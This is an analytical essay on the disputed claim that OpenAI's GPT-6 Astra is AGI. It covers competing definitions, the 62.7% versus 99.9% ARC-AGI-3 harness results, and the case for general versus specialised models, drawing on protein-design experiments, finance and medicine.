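OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left people to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI. His own view was "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). The following Monday, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

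Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, from a podcast recorded before Brockman's announcement. He called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", and said that declaring it would have no significance. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

Altman began 2025 confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but by August he was already saying that the term was not useful, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. Yet on 30 August 2026 the Japanese news site Ledge.ai (2026) reported that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that could be called AGI. Within a week of each other, the chief executive apparently expected AGI in a few months and the president thought it had arrived. They presumably had the same information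 about Astra, and nothing suggests that they disagreed about what it could do.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI. Instead, he said, it turned out to be "almost this blurry thing", and he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". On this account, the term is vague because people place the threshold at different points on the same scale.

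Some of Brockman's critics judged Astra on other scales, though. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A model with such failures could still fit OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Brockman and Walsh could therefore both be right about Astra, so at least part of their disagreement comes from the ambiguity of the term "AGI".

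Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned the term's unclear borders by asking which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. She also objected to the definition in OpenAI's charter because it ranks economic productivity above care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning. More data about Astra could not resolve that objection, because it concerns what people ought to value. Johnson concluded that Astra was not AGI, on the grounds that no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That seems too quick, because without a standard it is as hard to justify confidently denying that Astra is AGI as it is to justify claiming that it is.

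The term therefore has all three problems. Ambiguity seems the most serious, because people applied different definitions to Astra as well as different cut-offs.

### The missing test

A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test is generally accepted.

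Its list mixes the Turing test, the employment test and the ARC puzzles with making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, attending university as a robot student, playing Atari games and driving a car. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something its designers can't explain from its design. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Their threshold is unusually clear, but the people who announced AGI in September had never agreed to it.

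Some of the evidence also came from systems other than Astra. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the society had only results from earlier GPT models. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The society points out that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems can do together, which matters for any definition that requires a single general system.

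Walsh doubts that a single test will ever exist, because of the word "general". Even with a large collection of tests, people would still have to agree on which tests to include and how much each one counts, and the definitions differ on those same choices.

### 62.7% or 99.9%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported in its opening paragraph that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules players must work out for themselves. That figure spread after the launch. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness.

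Playing a game takes many separate requests to the model. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write for itself. The other harness, the "provider adapter", uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra both ways at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

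| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at full effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

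Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This made the improvement look even larger than it was, because the older score came from the standard harness. The Next Web published the same comparison but disclosed which harness the older score came from. OpenAI had already argued in July that the standard harness understated what its models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its history.

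Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. The standard score of 62.7% matters more to someone who thinks AGI must manage without special equipment, and the adapter score of 99.9% to someone who thinks of AGI as a complete system. Hendrycks and Burnell have the same disagreement about harnesses, and it makes a difference of 37 points to Astra's score.

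In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. It called the result a major milestone but did not call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard in response to the result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not think they represent the complexity of the real world. Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, but he wanted to know how robust that ability was and expected trouble with open-ended tasks.

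Later models have made the score even less useful. On 17 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 95.8% on the older ARC-AGI-2. By then, six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-3. If a near-perfect score were enough to qualify as AGI, all three companies would have built it within about eleven weeks.

### The claim that AGI was already here

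Other people had reached Brockman's conclusion months earlier, about weaker models. The February 2026 post *AGI is Here* called Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 "minimum viable AGI" because they could think, plan, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, looked at models from about the same time and concluded that they fell short on all four of the definitions he considered most prominent. Much of the difference lies in the word "attempt". Todd's definitions require a system to do the tasks about as well as people or better. (One of his examples of failure, a children's Pokémon game, soon went out of date. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed.)

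The most developed version of the claim appeared in Nature in 2026. Its authors were Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, and three colleagues there, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Erika Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the article, explains that they deliberately avoided looking for one decisive test. When we meet a person, we don't give them a test of general intelligence. We gather evidence, and more demanding evidence makes us more confident. Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers:

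- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and shows competent practical and creative reasoning.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded that leading language models had already reached the first two tiers. Hardly any people reach the third tier, so general intelligence can't require it.

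Chen and colleagues also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. Making things up doesn't rule it out, because people have false memories. Nor does lacking a body, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Their definition also leaves out speed, profitability and autonomy. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems", so its definition conflicts with theirs.

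This is a serious answer to the third premise. If we can recognise general intelligence in people without an agreed test, perhaps we can do the same for machines. But the method is weak because it relies on inference from a sample. When a person solves doctoral problems in physics, we can safely assume that they can also remember a conversation from yesterday or book a hotel. We can't assume this of a model, because its strengths and weaknesses don't come in the usual human combinations.

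Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar point in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even ones they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, language models often gave news sources the same final ratings as human evaluators. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

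Later events have weakened some of their case. They played down AI's results on open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems were obscure. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem in graph theory. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining a term whose meaning had been stable for years. Early definitions don't really support this, since they ranged from industrial usefulness to a program with worries and feelings.

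Dropping the term "AGI" and asking what the two sides still disagree about can show how much of this dispute is about words. They would agree that the models pass hard exams and make strange mistakes. They might well disagree about how reliably the models' skills carry over to unfamiliar situations, and researchers can investigate that without deciding whether to call the models AGI.

### Clear from afar, unclear nearby

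Toner thinks "AGI" was once a useful term. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at the centre. While AI was far from all of them, the differences hardly mattered, and the word indicated a general direction away from programs that did only one job. Today's systems already meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the word no longer indicates a clear direction. One person who says "AGI" may mean a current chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third something that works exactly like a human brain.

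Her explanation is that AI has progressed unevenly. Its abilities are "jagged", far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others, so years could separate the dates on which systems meet different definitions. If machines had advanced smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Her explanation also fits Todd's finding that four definitions led to the same answer in early 2026, since different definitions do little harm until a system meets some of them and not others.

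Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that a destination can be clear from afar and unclear nearby, which is a partial defence of the term. A commenter on *AGI is Here* gives the example of asking which way your house is, which makes sense from across the city but not from the hallway. The confusion on arrival doesn't show that the directions were bad or that the house never existed.

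Toner could accept all of this. She grants that love, justice and freedom are fuzzy but useful concepts, and objects to using the term "AGI" now that we are so close to it. A driver in Edinburgh can follow signs to London without knowing where London begins, but someone in an outer suburb who asks if they live in London has to specify whether they mean for taxes, postcodes or bus fares. The defence of vague words therefore works well when AGI is a long-term goal, but badly when someone announces that we have reached it.

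She would keep the term "superintelligence" for now because, though it is fuzzy too, superintelligence is still far enough away for the term to be useful. For nearer events, she prefers specific milestones, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, or AI that no longer needs people to supply it with energy and chips.

### Phlogiston and word processors

The philosopher Shannon Vallor made a more radical objection in October 2025, calling general intelligence an "outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real". She compared it to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. In her view, scientists now break intelligence down into many separate capabilities, which explain everything the old idea was supposed to explain.

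Vallor objects that the term AGI, like "phlogiston", refers to nothing real, which is a different problem from vagueness. Chemists could have defined phlogiston precisely, and it still would not have existed. If Vallor is right, better definitions of AGI are a waste of effort, and researchers should study the particular capabilities that interest them.

In *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, the blogger 4gravitons agrees with much of this as a point about science but thinks AGI makes sense as a kind of product. "Word processor" is not a scientific category either, but everyone knows roughly what to expect from one. Word processors do a bundle of tasks that typists and secretaries used to do, and they changed office work without taking over everything a secretary did in the 1960s. On this view, AGI would be a machine that does a much larger bundle of intellectual tasks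 well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone.

The reply answers part of Vallor's argument. Phlogiston was supposed to explain why things burn, whereas OpenAI's charter and the DeepMind levels only describe what a system can do, and a description doesn't need a hidden substance behind it. Her objection still applies to anyone who treats a high score on one test as a sign of some inner quality that will show up everywhere else, which is roughly the step from "Astra has mastered ARC-AGI-3" to "Astra is AGI". The comparison with word processors is also limited, because a shopper can try out a word processor in an afternoon, but nobody can try an AI system on most of the intellectual work in an economy.

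### Whether AGI is a milestone

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argue that decisions should not depend on the term. They published *AGI is not a milestone* in 2025, when people were debating whether OpenAI's o3 model was AGI. They contrast AGI with the goal of the Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb. Nobody could miss a nuclear explosion, and the bomb had immediate effects on the war and on world politics. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable moment of arrival nor immediate effects, and they think a company's declaration that it has built AGI will give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

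Kapoor and Narayanan divide definitions into three kinds and find a fault in each. Some, like the one in OpenAI's charter, concern a system's effect on the world. But whether AI outperforms people at most jobs also depends on laws, institutions and other inventions, so no laboratory test of the system alone could settle the question. For example, even a very capable AI can't replace a medical researcher if society refuses to let it run experiments on people. Other definitions concern what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which is very hard to observe. The rest rely on behaviour in tests, but developers can build systems that do well on tests without being useful. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect. Brockman also talked about how people would look back on Astra.

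Todd thinks there is a good reason to single out human-level AI. An AI that can do only some of what people do is a tool that makes workers more productive. One that can do almost everything would be more like an addition to the workforce, and if it could also do AI research, progress might speed up enormously. Kapoor and Narayanan expect adoption to take decades whatever the technology can do. They admit that they could be wrong about self-improving AI and want early warning of it. But they point out that a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI.

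The two sides are closer than they appear on what to do about the term. Todd also recommends naming the ability that matters, such as automating AI research or doing most remote jobs at the cost of a skilled worker. He describes milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that begin with an "Automated Coder" able to replace a leading AI company's entire software engineering staff. Such terms can also have problems. For example, "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, describes an effect that matters but doesn't help anyone tell in advance which systems will have it.

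OpenAI's handling of Astra mostly fits Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. Brockman let listeners decide whether to call the model AGI. Walsh suspects that the label matters for raising money, but OpenAI's decisions about the release depended on a narrower criterion, the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios, the company slowed the launch to add safety tests after finding that Astra might reach this level. OpenAI then limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. "Well-protected" is also vague, but testers can use it to decide what kind of system to try the model on.

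## One general model or many specialised ones

Kapoor, Narayanan and Todd would all rather name a particular ability than argue about AGI. That preference doesn't by itself justify building a separate model for each ability. A company that sells tax software has no use for a model that writes sonnets, but training on everything, sonnets included, may still be the best way to get a model that is good at tax.

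*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are specialised, that AI can be extremely useful without being general, and that the field should aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. For example, it argues that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry. The best known of its four authors is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was a leading AI researcher at Meta.

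### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues think a good definition of general intelligence must be feasible, consistent and assessable. A feasible definition describes something that someone could in principle build. A consistent one describes something that is general. An assessable one comes with a clear measure of progress.

They find that the popular definitions of AGI all fail. No system with finite resources could do well in all the environments that Legg and Hutter's definition covers. Hendrycks and colleagues use an educated adult as the standard, which is inconsistent if adults do not have general intelligence. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers most economically valuable work, so a tester would need an ever-growing list of benchmarks.

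The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the name. If Hendrycks and colleagues called their scale "human-level breadth", its questions and scores would stay the same. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they set a field's goal, because the belief that people are general has led researchers to try to copy people. That is a reasonable objection to the goal, but it doesn't make the scale inconsistent.

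SAI is an intelligence that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to useful tasks they can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills and tasks. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, but they reject the word "general" and don't want to use human performance as the benchmark.

Their own definition has trouble with the third criterion. They use the word "useful" to exclude an infinite number of pointless tasks, but leave utility undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates and call the choice largely separate from their argument. That seems doubtful, because a tester who goes by market prices would choose different tasks from one who goes by public votes, and might rank the same systems differently.

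A measure of learning speed also needs a unit, such as elapsed hours or machine-hours. Suppose one system masters a task in two hours on 1,000 machines, and another takes ten hours on one machine. The first finishes five times faster, but it uses 2,000 machine-hours and the second uses ten. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure learning under realistic resource limits, but do not specify them. Developers could also shorten the learning time by training a system on very similar tasks beforehand. Chollet's formula would penalise this, but a measure based only on elapsed learning time would not.

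SAI must be able to learn to beat people at any human task, so it has to be a very general learner, even if each skill it acquires is narrow. Developers could therefore follow the call to specialise by adapting a single broad model to each job, although Goldfeder and colleagues expect a variety of models and designs.

Their case for variety includes a criticism of today's language models, which produce text one piece at a time. If each step has a chance *e* of going wrong, the chance of *n* correct steps in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that chance is about 37% after 100 steps. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, but current models sometimes do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (2026) describes a chemical analysis in which Claude overstated how many peaks had shifted in a reading, then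 noticed and corrected the mistake.

### Are people general?

LeCun had made the claim about people more bluntly in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people's sense that they are general is an illusion. His main example is chess, where searching through possible moves takes a lot of memory and speed, and people have little of either.

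The 2026 paper applies this to Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is excellent by human standards, but writing a program that plays much better isn't particularly difficult. Other animals can also do things that people can't, such as navigating by echo. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that evolution made people very good at adapting to tasks that mattered for survival and poor at adapting to others.

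Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well at everything. By "general", Hassabis means that a system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately like that. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. As for chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the 747.

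Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if a brain could learn anything computable with unlimited time and memory, real brains have limited amounts of both and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People don't notice this because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Humans can learn to solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to assign a yes-or-no answer to every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts. That number has more than 300,000 digits, and no brain could learn more than a negligible fraction of these assignments. However, nearly all of them are patternless lists of answers that nobody would ever want to learn. Human ability looks very broad when measured against the problems people actually have.

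Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. An ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, so meeting the standard in theory is little evidence of how intelligent a system is in practice. Neither side disputes that finite systems have limits or that people can learn a great many trades. They mostly disagree about whether to call that ability "general", and settling the question wouldn't help a hospital choose between a medical model and a general one.

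### What No Free Lunch proves

The paper's more technical support comes from the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns methods that search for the best solution to a problem. Any two such methods that never try the same solution twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem given the same weight. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for programs that learn from examples.

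For example, a lamp is either on or off each night, and a program sees two nights and has to predict the third. The rule "same as last night" is right in four of the eight possible sequences, and "the opposite of last night" is right in the other four. Any other rule is also right in four, because the lamp can be on or off on the third night whatever happened on the first two.

Now suppose that in a real house the lamp stays as it was on 90% of nights. The first rule is right 90% of the time and the second 10%. The tie disappeared because some sequences are more common than others, and the theorem doesn't apply to such cases. (Legg and Hutter's unequal weights avoid the tie in the same way.)

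Goldfeder and colleagues correctly use the theorem to argue against the idea of a system that is best at everything, but it doesn't support their suggestion that specialists will win. A specialist does no better than a generalist, or than random guessing, on average across all possible problems. Under the theorem, a single model could beat every specialist at law, cookery, programming and everything else people care about, as long as it did worse on enough of the patternless problems that nobody needs to solve.

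They also make this argument in terms of energy. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. But that only happens if the number of tasks grows without limit, and a software company might have fifty. The argument also assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others, whereas much of what a model learns about English grammar is useful for all fifty.

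### When tasks help or harm each other

Whether shared training helps depends on how much the tasks have in common. A neural network stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters, and training it on two tasks adjusts the same parameters for both. If one task requires a higher value for a parameter and the other requires a lower one, the resulting compromise may make the network worse at both tasks than two separate networks would be. Researchers call this negative transfer.

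Sharing one network between tasks can do harm when the tasks need different parameter values, and can help when they need similar values but have little data. For example, a network might have only one parameter, with an error on each task equal to the squared distance between that parameter and the task's ideal value. If task A needs the value 1 and task B needs −1, two separate networks can each reach an error of zero, while a shared network does best overall with the value 0, which gives an error of 1 on each task. If both tasks instead need roughly the same value and each has only ten noisy examples, a shared network can learn from all twenty, which halves the variance of its estimate.

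Real models have billions of parameters, so different tasks don't always have to share the same ones. Many developers also divide parts of the network into blocks called experts. A small component, the router, sends each piece of text to one or a few of these experts, and the rest stay idle. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission by developers that a uniform general model doesn't work well, since models with experts perform best by specialising internally.

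This is partly right, but developers also have a simpler reason to use experts: they can add parameters without doing more computation for each piece of text. They don't usually assign one expert to law and another to medicine. The division of labour develops during training and need not match any recognisable subject. In any case, the customer still gets one model that handles both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a system might fold both proteins and laundry well if it specialised internally in this way, which weakens the case for selling two systems.

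Goldfeder and colleagues defend specialised models while agreeing with Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which seems to count against such models too. Sutton, a computer scientist, observed that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. They think that as computing power grows, the builders of a protein model will need to know less about proteins, but the model will still benefit from training only on proteins. This is consistent with Sutton's essay, but whether it is true is an empirical question, and the results differ from one field to another.

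### AlphaFold, finance and medicine

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialised model for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. In a 2020 contest, teams predicted shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, and the next best method's was 2.8. The result shows how good a specialist can be, but it isn't evidence that specialists beat general models, because the other leading entrants were also specialised and no general model of the time could have made a serious attempt.

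Finance offers an early direct comparison. In 2023 the data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, using training text that was about half financial documents. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published results with those of OpenAI's general models. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names of people and organisations.

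A general model also beat a specialised one in medicine. Med-PaLM 2, Google's adaptation of its general PaLM 2 model to medical questions, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In November 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without further medical training. Their method, Medprompt, finds solved questions similar to the new one and shows them to the model with worked reasoning. It then asks the new question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. GPT-4 had scored about 82% with a plain prompt.

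Both results are now old, and neither isolates the effect of specialisation. BloombergGPT did worse than a model whose maker had invested far more in it, and Bloomberg's comparison suggests that training on financial text helped when models were the same size. Medprompt's gain of about eight points came from the harness, and a similar harness might have improved Med-PaLM 2. Still, a bank or hospital in 2023 had to choose among the models that existed, and a specialised model that took a year to build could be worse than the next general model by the time it was finished.

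### Protein design in 2026

Proteins should be difficult for a general model, since AlphaFold succeeded by specialising in them. Two experiments in 2026 tested how well general models could design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do.

In August, Anthropic had two of its general models work on their own to design proteins that would bind to 15 targets. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that they succeeded on 14 of the targets, and that 22% to 35% of the designs bound, depending on the setup. Outside laboratories confirmed 354 binders among 1,320 designs, or 27%. Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as typical for the field. For the target RBX1, 40% of one model's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the entries people had submitted to a competition.

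Claude chose where on the target to bind, but it used existing specialised models to generate candidate proteins and others to screen them. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, lists seven of these models and says there were others. He also points to the prompt, which contained about 30,000 tokens of instruction on which tools to use, when to use them and which scores to trust. The result therefore also depended on knowledge that people had written down and, in one of the setups, on up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories that tested the designs, expects this division of labour to continue, with general models planning the work, specialised models predicting and designing, and automated laboratories taking the measurements.

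In a more ambitious effort in November, OpenAI used general models to design proteins by reasoning and writing code, according to its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of binders for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is only rough because the two experiments used partly different targets. Of the 35 binders, 18 attached to a single target and only one to another.

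The general models did better in some of OpenAI's computer tests. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives most of these figures:

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% (an unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
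| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Binders that worked in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in an earlier experiment) |

GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on the first task, so the model that beat RFdiffusion there was one that customers couldn't use. Some of the computer tests may also reward memory, since the models could have seen the answers in training. The general models were still weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does.

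These results don't fit the slogan about proteins and laundry very well. Within a few years, general models went from being useless at protein design to beating specialised ones at some parts of it. Yet both companies' laboratory results relied on specialised models, and nobody has published a controlled comparison with and without them. For a drug company in late 2026, the sensible choice is probably a general model that can run specialised tools.

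Specialised models can also come from general ones. OpenAI made GPT-4b micro, a model for protein engineering, from a scaled-down version of its general GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a larger model for biology and drug discovery, which beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of eleven kinds of research task, a modest advantage. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes an update that added the coding and tool-use abilities of the newer general model GPT-5.5, so progress on the general model improved the specialised one too.

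Companies also have a safety reason to keep a separate biology model. A model that is good at designing proteins could help someone make a weapon, and OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to organisations it has vetted. In August, The Next Web reported that Anthropic was blocking protein design on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model. A laboratory could therefore be unable to use the best general model for this work.

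### Small models for repeated jobs

Lower price is often a better reason than greater skill to choose a specialised model. A product that sorts a million support messages a day makes the same small judgement about each one, so a developer who uses a large model pays for a great deal of knowledge that the task doesn't require.

In *LoRA Land* (2024), Justin Zhao and colleagues took ten small open models, with at most about eight billion parameters, and trained a copy of each one for each of 31 narrow tasks. The 310 resulting models beat GPT-4 by an average of ten points. The comparison favoured the small models, because they had been trained on examples of the task being tested, while GPT-4 was given only a prompt. But it is realistic for a company that has thousands of past examples.

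The method left the original model unchanged and trained a small add-on for each task. One chip could hold the general model and 25 add-ons, and switch between the add-ons as requests came in. It is hard to say whether this counts as one model or 25.

Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia made the economic case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They wrote that running a model with seven billion parameters costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that, in three open-source agents, small specialised models could reliably handle between 40% and 70% of the requests sent to large ones. These estimates did not come from rebuilding and testing the agents, and the models in both papers are now old. The reasoning still holds for jobs that are frequent, narrow and stable. If the job keeps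 changing, the company has to collect new examples and retrain the specialised model, while a general model may only need a new prompt.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published before large language models became common, K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a world of many bounded systems, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. He rejected the picture of AGI as one agent with its own goals.

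Drexler started from the fact that engineers build services for particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and give each one a task, a budget and a stopping point. AI research also consists of such jobs, so he expected engineers to automate it gradually in the same way. Eventually, one of the services would develop new services. The whole collection could then do any task, or quickly produce a service that does, although no single part of it would be a general agent. Drexler thought this would be safer, because people could inspect the parts and use some services to check others.

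He thought the specialised parts could have broad knowledge. A translation service, for example, may need to know a lot about the world to translate well, even though its only job is to translate. It is therefore a mistake to read him as predicting narrow training.

Critics doubted that the services would stay bounded. Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that customers would pay more for a system that acts than for one that advises and waits. He also expected agents to learn better, because they can choose which information to gather. Another objection is that some work is hard to divide between services. The head of a company has to combine what the lawyers, engineers and customers say, and much is lost if a different service handles each conversation. A large set of services that call on each other might also behave like one agent that nobody designed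 or fully understands, even if each service is harmless alone.

Events have partly supported both sides. Claude's protein campaign used about a dozen specialised tools that each did one job, which looks rather like Drexler's collection of services. But a general model planned the work and ran for up to 48 hours without supervision, which is closer to what Branwen expected.

### Narrow tests, broad models

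In *Generality in Generative AI is an Illusion*, the software consultancy SEP argues for narrowness from a developer's perspective. It points out that most applications never need to both summarise a research paper and write a poem, so developers should ask which model performs best on the tasks in their own product. They may end up with a cheap model for tagging, a stronger one for long documents and a very cautious one for legal review. SEP still calls language models general-purpose tools, and all three could be general models.

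Product fitness requires a narrow test, which a broad model can pass. Whether a specialised model passes it more cheaply or reliably depends on the job, how many examples the developer has, and how soon a better general model will come out. Preferring fitness over AGI therefore doesn't commit anyone to specialised models or to the most capable general model. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that the jaggedness Toner describes can appear even within a single field. The stronger of the two Claude models failed on TNFα, one of Anthropic's 15 targets and the protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks. The weaker one designed binders that worked on the human, monkey and mouse versions, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

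## What makes a model fit for a product

Whether a model is fit for a product depends on the model and its harness, the tasks, the user, and the consequences of an error. If any of these changes, a fit model can become unfit, so examining the model alone can't show whether it is fit.

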